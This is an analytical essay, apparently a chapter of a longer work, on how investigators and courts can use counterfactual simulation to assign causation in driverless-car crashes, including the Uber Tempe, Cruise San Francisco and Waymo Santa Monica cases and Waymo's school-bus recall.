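In 2025 Zhou generated 60,480 variants of a typical rear-end crash by changing both cars' speeds, the gap between them and how hard the front car braked. He treated the Apollo driving system as a black box, looking only at how each scene ended, so the same approach would work with an end-to-end network. He sorted the variants by how close the cars came to colliding. This helps an investigator because a crash well inside the range of conditions that produce collisions would still occur in simulation if the reconstruction were slightly wrong, while one near the edge might not.

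To save time, Zhou used a search that concentrates on dangerous scenes, and it found 97 percent of the variants that ended in a crash. This is efficient for a developer, but the share of crashes among the variants searched would be misleading in court because the search favors dangerous scenes. To estimate how often the policy fails, an expert needs variants chosen evenly or in proportion to how often they occur on real roads.

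Altered scenes can also be unrealistic. Turning down the brightness of an image doesn't reproduce headlight glare or the grain of a camera at night, and deleting a pedestrian may leave her shadow behind. The network may then be reacting to the editing. A useful check is to remove an object and put the same object back. If the policy's behaviour changes, the editing is affecting the result. Simulated traffic can also behave unrealistically. Some of the "unavoidable" collisions that Nishiyama and colleagues found happened because another simulated car left its course and headed straight for the one being tested.

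The same problem complicates a result from Oh and Lee, who masked objects in accident videos to test vision-language models, which take in images and write text. Some developers hope that such models will drive better if they first explain what would have prevented an accident. In the study, the models changed their decisions about as often when the masked object was irrelevant as when it had caused the accident, while people changed theirs only when the mask hid the cause. The models may have been reacting partly to the mask itself.

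But other evidence in the study supports the same conclusion. Training the models to give counterfactual reasons made them more cautious without changing which parts of the image they attended to. One model's accuracy rose from 22 to 46 percent in scenes that called for stopping, but fell from 59 to 45 percent in scenes that called for keeping speed. The models were small and specially trained for the study. Even so, if a car outputs the explanation "I braked because of the cyclist", an investigator should test it by removing the cyclist from the scene.

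### When either fault would have been enough

The but-for test fails when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. The harm would still occur if only one were corrected, so neither is a but-for cause, even though the harm had a cause. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

Uber's one-second pause and its braking limits are a good example from the Tempe crash. The estimates from the log give these results:

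| | Pause kept | Pause removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's braking limits | Hits her at about 39 mph | Hits her at about 35 mph |
| Full braking at once | Hits her at about 36 mph | Stops just short |

Removing only the pause doesn't prevent the collision, and neither does removing only the limits.

In 2005 Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases, and Judson and colleagues describe it as the canonical treatment. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it when some other factors are set to suitable values, provided those values don't prevent the outcome by themselves. Suppose the analyst gives Uber's car full braking. The car still hits Herzberg with the pause in place but stops without it, so the pause was an actual cause. Removing the pause and then testing the braking limits shows in the same way that the limits were also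 a cause.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the analyst may hold other factors only at the values they actually had. Under this version, the pause and the limits form a joint cause, and neither is a cause alone. Two experts using different versions could therefore agree on all four results in the table and still disagree about whether the pause caused the crash.

In the classic example, two fires merge and burn down a house, and American courts have generally treated each fire as a cause. The problem is even smaller in a case like Tempe, because both faults belonged to Uber and a claimant could propose an alternative design that corrected both. It would matter more if one company had supplied the brakes and another the software, since each could truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its mistake.

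The analyst should test suspected faults in combination as well as one at a time. Testing every combination takes four sets of runs for two faults but 1,024 for ten, so they need a shortlist.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, but she survived.

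Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table is based on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines their timelines. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
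| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | – |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
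| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

Exponent wrote that it was "not possible to assign a single root cause" and found no hardware or software failure. It looked for the causes of each event separately, which is the right approach because the pedestrian suffered three distinct harms.

The first was the Nissan's impact, which no plausible change to the Cruise car would have prevented.

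The second was the Cruise car's impact. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true", and it doesn't rule out other but-for causes. Exponent found that the Cruise car would not have touched the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane. The figures support this, though the margin is thin. Stopping from 18.4 mph at 7.5 m/s² takes about 4.5 metres, and she was about 6.6 metres away. That leaves a quarter of a second for the software to respond and the brakes to take hold, but the software took more than half a second to send the braking command.

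Testing what would have happened if the Cruise car had braked when the Nissan hit her gives a much firmer result. The car was then about 23 metres from where it would hit her, and could have stopped in that distance with gentle braking of about 1.3 m/s². One of its cameras had recorded the Nissan's impact. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track her through such an event, but a car can slow down after a collision in the next lane without predicting where the pedestrian will land.

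An analyst could also start the test earlier, when the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It sped up because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule on slowing for pedestrians in crosswalks. A slower car would have been further back when the Nissan threw her, so the acceleration was probably a but-for cause too. Cruise could reply that this was a coincidence of timing, since she did leave the lane as predicted. The claimant would answer that drivers slow down near pedestrians partly because something unexpected may happen.

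The dragging is the easiest harm to analyse. The car had stopped, and it would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed still. This test requires no estimate of a reaction time or a path, so the probability of necessity is close to 1. The Nissan's driver was also a but-for cause of the dragging, but that does not explain why the car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent blamed for the car continuing to drive. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on the type of object and the point of impact, and it had registered this one as a side impact. An analyst with access to the software could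 correct the errors one at a time and in combination to see which corrections would have kept the car still.

A simpler change would not depend on correcting any of them. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from a remote worker before moving again. Remote staff were receiving its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, and one later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood. If the car had waited for their permission, they would very probably have told it not to move.

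The same method can show what a safeguard achieved. The car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet if her legs had not made a wheel slip. The software responded to the slip by slowing the car to a stop, without ever recognising that a person was underneath.

Someone who saw only Cruise's first account would not have known to ask about the dragging. The video Cruise showed reporters ended just before its own car hit the woman. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise staff tried to show regulators the full 45-second video the next day, but that connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

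## Which driver should the system be compared with?

Calling a crash avoidable means that some driver would have avoided it. The Cruise car could have missed the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but that counts against the car only if it should have driven as well as a driver who would have braked then. An analyst therefore has to choose a reference driver, a modelled human or machine to put in the same scene. Even calling a crash physically unavoidable assumes a reference driver, usually one with perfect reflexes who arrives at the same speed as the real car.

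### Average drivers and rival machines

The average driver is a poor standard for judging a single crash. Averages include people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, and in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out that this makes them hard to turn into a standard for a machine. Removing one bad habit from the statistics doesn't solve the problem, because in research they cite, drivers who stayed off their phones were more likely to do something else distracting. The average is useful for predicting whether a fleet of machines would save lives, but in a single crash it would excuse a car for hitting someone whenever enough human drivers would have been looking elsewhere.

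A rival system is a more demanding comparison. Tesla's track tests in *Benavides* and Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash both used it. If another company's car would have stopped, a claimant has evidence that a better design was practicable, because that design already exists. But nobody can buy a competitor's driverless taxi to test it, and its sensors sit in different places, so the crashed car's log doesn't contain what they would have recorded.

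The rival system may also drive badly. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner provided three links to video footage, and NHTSA listed no crashes. If the allegation is true, Tesla's robotaxis would set a low standard for driving in school zones.

Most reference drivers are therefore idealised humans. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) survey these models in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They distinguish being careful, which they interpret as recognising risk in time, from being competent, which means handling the car well in a critical situation. A driver can have one quality without the other. For example, someone with excellent reflexes may still drive too fast past a school, and most of the argument over the Santa Monica crash is about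 that possibility.

### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober person who is looking at the danger when it develops. Its response time follows a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising evidence of danger to the end of the surprising event. It is short when a child runs out from behind an SUV and longer when a car drifts gradually across a lane marking, so NIEON reacts faster to the child. Waymo fitted the line relating ramp-up time to reaction time using data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. This is better than using one fixed reaction time, because people respond at different speeds to different dangers.

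The difficulty is deciding when the danger began. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to "start the clock". Waymo's approach starts it when the first surprising evidence appears, and treats the response as a result of accumulating evidence. If a child comes out from behind a parked car, that could be when her head becomes visible, when she steps into the lane, or at some point in between.

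Once NIEON responds, its braking grows at a constant rate up to a maximum, according to Wang and colleagues:

braking after *t* seconds = the smaller of (rate × *t*) and the maximum

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo also simulates NIEON swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best of the three results. A real driver has to pick one response without knowing how it will turn out, so NIEON is a demanding standard in the last second before a crash. Real drivers also look away from the road sometimes, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human performs at NIEON's level.

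NIEON is also adjustable. Changing the intercept is similar to choosing a faster or slower percentile of drivers. As a sensible precaution, Waymo uses a smaller intercept, and so a quicker driver, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. But an expert who receives a NIEON result needs to know which intercept produced it.

Waymo uses NIEON to help decide whether new software is ready for the road. The software must do at least as well as NIEON in each group of similar scenes, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. For a child pedestrian, Waymo counts a collision as a serious-injury event when the estimated chance of such an injury reaches 1.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for an adult. Because Waymo pools the results within each group, software can pass while doing worse than NIEON in some scenes, so a pass is only weak evidence about a particular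 crash.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes in Chandler

An earlier Waymo study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), compared the company's software with the people who had crashed. The researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and ran each crash again, which gave 91 simulations. In 52, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move began the conflict. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to that move.

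In the initiator's role, the software avoided every crash. That is partly to be expected, because many initiators do things like run a red light, and a program that stops at red lights never starts that kind of crash. In the responder's role, it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. The remaining 8 percent were largely unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

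In 63 percent of the responder crashes that the software avoided, it needed no urgent manoeuvre because the emergency never developed. The car had, for example, kept a safer gap. Scanlon and colleagues stressed how important this kind of driving was.

The companion study, which introduced NIEON as the comparison, left those cases out. It covered the 16 simulations in which the Waymo car had to brake or swerve urgently:

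| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Crashes made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Crashes not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

The software also left a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in each of the 16. To isolate the emergency response, Scanlon and colleagues started NIEON at the speed the Waymo car was travelling when the conflict began, so that it "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test. The modelled human therefore benefited from any caution in the software's approach, and also started too fast if the software did.

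Both studies have serious limits. Waymo tested its own software, and the researchers relied on police reports, which are a poor source for speeds and positions in the seconds before impact. They also started from crashes in which human driving had ended in a death, so the sample has no scenes that people handle well and software might not, such as a stopped school bus. In the companion study, the difference in prevented crashes was only two out of 16.

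The results also describe old software, from 2021 or earlier, on the streets of one Arizona suburb. SAE International reissued the companion study as a technical paper in April 2026 (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*), but it reports the same 16 conflicts and the same percentages, so it isn't a test of Waymo's current cars.

### The "competent and careful" driver

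UN Regulation 157 does not allow a lane-keeping system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation defines preventability by "the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver". This definition covers three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals something slower.

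The regulation has two models of this driver, neither of which can steer to avoid a collision. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes both in detail. In the first model, when another car is cutting in, the driver begins to perceive the danger once that car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². In the second model, the driver responds in proportion to the threat, slowing early and gently at up to 4 m/s², and braking at up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent.

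Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes, recorded in the cars of American volunteers, in which another driver had cut in abruptly. They replaced the real driver's braking with each model's response. The first model generally braked later than the people had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first model was not competent and careful, and that the second seemed overly careful.

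The three crashes are weaker evidence than the pattern of late braking across the whole sample. The researchers chose events in which the real drivers avoided a collision, so a model exactly as good as those drivers, but with slightly different timing, might have crashed in a few.

Regulation 157 therefore contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, and they can give different results on whether a crash was preventable. The new UN Regulation 185 for driverless systems leaves the choice of driver even more open. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the competent and careful driver is a general concept, each manufacturer is expected to explain how it applies the concept, and no single approach is presumed to be better. This leaves room for better models than those in Regulation 157, but it also lets a manufacturer choose the driver its system is compared with.

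### The crash outside the school

The Waymo car in Santa Monica had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school. According to the NTSB, it then turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph, past the queue of vehicles in the opposite lane. Before she crossed, the girl had got out of the last vehicle in the queue through its right rear door, on the side facing away from the Waymo car.

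The car braked and hit her near its right headlight. She was crossing from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its front. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to pull over. This was much safer than what the Cruise car did in 2023.

Police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to WRGA News (2026). Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the speed as 6 mph and describes hard braking, but its narrative omits the car's approach speed of 17 mph.

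The published figures don't show that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, as Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concluded. The article's reason was that the 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) back. Braking took up roughly three of those metres. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in the remaining distance by accelerating gently, at less than 1 m/s². The car's log would show whether it did.

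The NTSB's account is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. NHTSA has not announced a finding on whether the car exercised appropriate caution.

### Where 14 mph comes from

Waymo's figure of 14 mph for a fully attentive human came from what it calls its "peer-reviewed model", probably NIEON. Waymo published only the resulting speed, not the response time, the intercept or the moment from which the response time was measured. A rough calculation still shows how large a difference in reactions the claim implies.

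Suppose both drivers approach at 17 mph (7.60 m/s) and brake at a constant 8 m/s². The distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is the difference between the squares of the speeds, divided by twice the braking:

- The Waymo car slows to 6 mph (2.68 m/s): (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ 16 = 3.16 metres.
- The human slows to 14 mph (6.26 m/s): (7.60² − 6.26²) ÷ 16 = 1.16 metres.

The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which is 0.26 seconds at 7.60 m/s. A computer could quite plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person. The human's car would also reach the girl about 0.18 seconds sooner than the Waymo car did. If she was running at 3 m/s, she would have been about half a metre further back along her path, still in front of the car. On these assumptions, Waymo's comparison of the two reactions holds up.

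If the same human approached at 12 mph (5.36 m/s), the outcome would depend on how far ahead the girl appeared, which depends on how long the Waymo car took to start braking. If it took 0.2 seconds, she appeared 7.60 × 0.2 + 3.16 = 4.68 metres ahead. The human, whose delay is 0.46 seconds, would travel 5.36 × 0.46 = 2.47 metres before braking and another 5.36² ÷ 16 = 1.80 metres while braking. The human's car would therefore stop after 4.27 metres, about 40 centimetres short of her.

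The table gives the same calculation for other speeds, and for a driver with the reaction time of the first model in Regulation 157.

| Driver | Approach speed | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | 0.20 s | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Waymo's car | 15 mph | 0.20 s | Stops about 50 cm short |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 0.46 s | Hits her at 25 mph, before braking |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 0.46 s | Hits her at 14 mph |
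| Attentive human | 15 mph | 0.46 s | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | 0.46 s | Stops about 40 cm short |
| Regulation 157 reaction time | 17 mph | 1.15 s | Hits her at 17 mph, before braking |

The 0.2 seconds is a guess, and 0.46 seconds would be very quick for a person, so both delays were probably longer. If the car took longer to brake, the girl must have been further away when she appeared, which would give the human at 12 mph more room to stop. That driver stops in time as long as the Waymo car's delay was more than about 0.02 seconds.

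The example also assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and that the girl appears the same distance ahead of every driver. A car that had driven more slowly from the corner would have been further back when she ran out, and might not have hit her for that reason alone. Keeping the distance fixed excludes this effect of timing and measures only how much a lower speed helps a driver to stop.

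### Does the comparison start too late?

Philip Koopman, the engineer who proposed judging automated cars as "computer drivers", objects that Waymo compares its car with an attentive human only from the moment the child comes into view. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026), he argues that a careful and competent person would already have been driving differently because of the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles. He considers a child appearing from between vehicles an ordinary event at school dropoff.

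Koopman accepts that models like NIEON are useful but says they omit half of what makes a good driver. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly say that simulation testing in general concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects the overall quality of the driving.

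Waymo's Chandler results support him too. Most of the responder crashes that its software avoided there never became emergencies. Waymo counted this in the software's favour, so it can't consistently treat the approach to the school as irrelevant. When NIEON starts at the Waymo car's speed, the comparison can't show that the speed was too high, because both drivers are going equally fast.

Koopman also suggested to Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route. This is less persuasive, because the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Waymo could have chosen a drop-off point a few streets away, but some cars still have to drive past schools in the morning. The drop-off does strengthen his main argument. After stopping outside the school and driving alongside the queue, the car had plenty of evidence about the kind of street it was on.

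Waymo can reasonably reply that its car was doing 17 mph where the law allowed 25, and that the attentive human in the table, driving at the limit, hits the girl at 25 mph before braking. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco made a similar point in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, saying that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. Many of the human drivers Waymo's car might replace on that street would probably have done worse.

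Waymo could add that 12 mph was picked with hindsight. Almost any crash becomes avoidable if the reference driver goes slowly enough, and Wang and colleagues warn that an overly careful reference driver would make automated cars too cautious to be useful. A critic who says the car should have been going slower needs to justify a particular speed without relying on knowledge of where the girl would run out.

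An expert could measure such a speed by filming 24th Street on ordinary school mornings and recording how fast attentive drivers pass the queue. If most of them slow to about 12 mph, Waymo's 17 mph looks careless, even though it was legal. If they drive at 20 mph, Koopman's criticism is much weaker, although a court could still decide that the local habit was negligent. Waymo fitted NIEON's reaction time to human data and could fit its approach speed in the same way. Until someone does this, the 14 mph figure is reasonable evidence that the car reacted quickly, but not that it approached at the right speed.

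### What the video could settle

Missy Cummings, the claimants' expert in *Benavides*, told Axios that Waymo should release its video of the crash, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video matters because the result of the calculation depends on when she first became visible. At 17 mph, the Waymo car needed only about 45 centimetres more to stop, a distance it covered in 0.06 seconds. The attentive human needed about 2.4 metres more, or a third of a second. If part of the girl, perhaps her head above a bonnet, was visible a third of a second before Waymo's model started timing, the modelled human should also have stopped from 17 mph. Waymo's claim to have outperformed a person would then be wrong, even under its own model.

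The video could equally help Waymo. It might show that no part of the girl was visible until she ran into the lane, or that the car had already slowed for the queue.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for most of what an outsider would need. It requested video from the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the software's planned paths and its predictions of how people around the car would move. It also asked about any simulations of the crash, how Waymo maps school zones, and how its cars detect groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces these questions but not the answers. With the requested material, NHTSA's investigators could check when the software first detected the girl, and whether it was treating the street as one outside a school at drop-off time or as an ordinary road with a 25 mph limit.

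## Do repeated failures or a later software fix prove a defect?

A claimant with thin evidence from one crash can point to earlier failures of the same software, or to a repair the company made afterwards. The company can respond with millions of miles in which its cars crashed less often than human drivers do. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of these arguments, because its cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company had updated its whole fleet.

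### A year of illegal passes

The federal investigation began with one media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus and down the far side, close to children who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

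Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, filmed 19 violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Austin ISD, the school district, wrote in its letter of complaint to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that in one of them the car drove on while a student was still in the road.

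| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that Waymo later recalled |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | The Atlanta incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo starts updating its cars and assures the Austin district that updates are in place |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes the update |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours |
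| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes an Austin bus after a remote worker's wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another car passes an Austin bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate |

### When is one incident like another?

American courts generally accept other incidents as proof of a defect only if they are "substantially similar" to the one in dispute. They are less strict when the claimant offers the incidents to show that the company knew of a danger. The Austin letter would be strong evidence that the company knew in a case about any later crash, whatever caused the earlier violations.

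When a mechanical part fails repeatedly, the repetition helps to show that the design is at fault and not one badly made copy. Every car running the same release of a learned policy has the same weights, so repetition isn't needed for that purpose. It instead shows how wide a range of situations the weakness affects. Unusual lights on a stopped bus might explain why a car passed it once, but a dozen passes at different stops and times of day suggest that the policy handles stopped buses badly in general.

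But the same outcome can have different causes. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo blames software that moved the car because the car seemed to be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and ties 12 citations to this behaviour. Cameras in Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven fall outside Waymo's explanation. Those cars may have been running older software or may have misread the bus, or Waymo may not have matched the records. Waymo also says that its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of such passes, which implies that some had happened before the increase.

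Two incidents can be similar even if the cars ran different software versions, and replay can show whether the difference matters. An expert can run the crash version of the software on the recording of an earlier incident. Open-loop replay works unusually well here because the car is standing still when it makes the bad decision, so the recorded images stay correct until it moves off. If the crash version also decides to go, the two releases share the weakness. The expert can then correct the suspected error, for example by changing the planner's input to show that the car isn't blocking anyone, and see whether the car now waits in both scenes. If it waits in one and still goes in the other, the incidents look similar but have different causes.

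Only the company can easily run this test. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for much of the data the test requires, including the software version in each incident, video from 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after, and a short explanation of the system's decision. NHTSA also asks how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can tell whether 19 violations came from a few hundred encounters or many thousands.

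### The remote worker's wrong answer

The incident of 12 January 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the policy from the wider operation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a clear, dry morning on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

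Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. The worker answered "No", the Waymo car drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed.

If the worker had said "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, so the mistake was probably a but-for cause. But the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and the worker's mistake may not be the only cause.

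The software had stopped correctly but was then uncertain about the reason for stopping, which needs explaining because it was daylight and the stop arms were extended. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was working with the district on tests to understand the buses' lighting patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem. The passing traffic may also have lowered the software's confidence in what it had detected. An analyst with access to the software could test this by deleting the other vehicles from the scene and checking whether the car still sent its query.

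The system also let a one-word answer from Michigan decide whether the car could move. If the car's own cameras detected the extended stop arm, a rule keeping the car stopped whenever they detected one would have made the mistaken answer harmless. Whether to include such a rule is a design choice, as is the wording of the question.

NHTSA avoids having to separate software from staff by defining the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". An injured person might not need to separate them either. Employers are generally liable for harm their workers carelessly cause on the job, so a claimant could sue over the wrong answer without proving a product defect. This would be harder if the worker was a contractor. School Bus Fleet has since reported that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how companies in this industry use remote staff.

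Whether to keep driving is entirely an operational decision. School districts in both Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours, according to Education Week (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists other precautions the company could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using tracking apps to keep away from buses. A refusal to take these steps could matter a great deal to a jury deciding whether Waymo was careless or whether to award punitive damages, but it doesn't show anything about the network's weights.

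### Did the update work?

The Austin district told Waymo that five of the company's 19 violations came after the letter of 5 November. All five cars could still have been running the old software, because Waymo was installing the update until 17 November and the last violation was filmed on or before the 14th. The dates therefore don't quite support the district's conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo could settle the point by checking which version each car had, and it should probably have told the district that the rollout would take another 12 days.

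Later incidents are better evidence. The Austin count was 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in about six school weeks, or 0.8 a week, compared with 1.5 a week during the autumn. The rate roughly halved, but with numbers this small, an unchanged rate of 1.5 a week would still produce five or fewer incidents in six weeks about one time in nine. So the Austin figures alone can't show that the update helped, though they do show that it didn't end the violations. Federal investigators added another incident, on 25 March, to their inquiry, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

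In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). That alone doesn't show that the update was ineffective, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and up to 35 school weeks followed. If the old software produced one incident a week and the update prevented 70 percent of them, there would be nine incidents before the update and about ten after.

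The total would help, but NHTSA keeps it confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The same article quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March. If that is right, something the company did in the spring probably worked much better than the November update. But a citation requires a camera or a witness. Koopman notes that Austin supplied most of the reports because its buses film offenders, while Atlanta depended on people witnessing the violations.

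### A later version as the better design

Suppose one of these cars had hit a child in October 2025 while passing a stopped bus. The claimant's expert reruns the crash with the November software release, and the car waits. The new release looks like a reasonable alternative design, since the company has already built it, tested it and installed it in every car.

The rerun would be good evidence that something in the new release prevents the crash. It wouldn't show which fix was responsible, because Waymo's update also included other changes to how its cars behave around school buses. To isolate the cause, the expert would need a version of the October software with only the priority-vehicle fault corrected.

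For this fault, Waymo would have only a weak objection that a later version relies on knowledge nobody had in October. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour and developed a change within the same month, then released it ahead of schedule. The filing mentions no new sensor or scientific advance.

The release from before August may be an even better alternative design for the claimant to point to. Waymo says that the behaviour appeared only with the August software, so the older version should wait in a replay of the same scene. If replay confirmed this, the claimant would have an alternative that Waymo had already used on public roads, and nobody could say it was conceived only in hindsight. Waymo's best answer would be that the older version drove worse in other ways, which is presumably why the company replaced it.

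Hindsight is a bigger problem when the fix comes from retraining. After a crash, engineers can add the recording and hundreds of variations on it to the training data. The next network will probably avoid that crash, even if it drives no better in general. Uber reran the Tempe crash with software its engineers had revised over six months, so its result may have the same problem. An expert can test for this by training a copy of the new network without the crash data. If the copy also avoids the crash, the improvement doesn't depend on having trained on it.

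The question remains whether a careful developer could have built the safer version before the crash. To answer it, the company would have to train the network again with the data, methods and computers it had when it released the crash version, adding only the proposed change. This is the most direct test, but it is expensive, and a claimant could hardly do it without the company's help.

A fix can also cause new failures. Waymo's repair stops the software from ranking clearing the way above waiting for a school bus, so a repaired car could stay stopped in front of an ambulance coming up behind it. Waiting may well be the right choice, but an expert who proposes the change has to test those scenes as well. Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones, filed with NHTSA, shows that such rankings are easy to get wrong, though there is no sign that the school-bus repair caused that fault.

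A fix that fails is also a poor alternative design. If the November release still passed buses in some encounters, Waymo could argue that it might not have avoided hitting the child either. That defence would be awkward because Waymo had said its fixes were sufficient.

### Rule 407 and recalls

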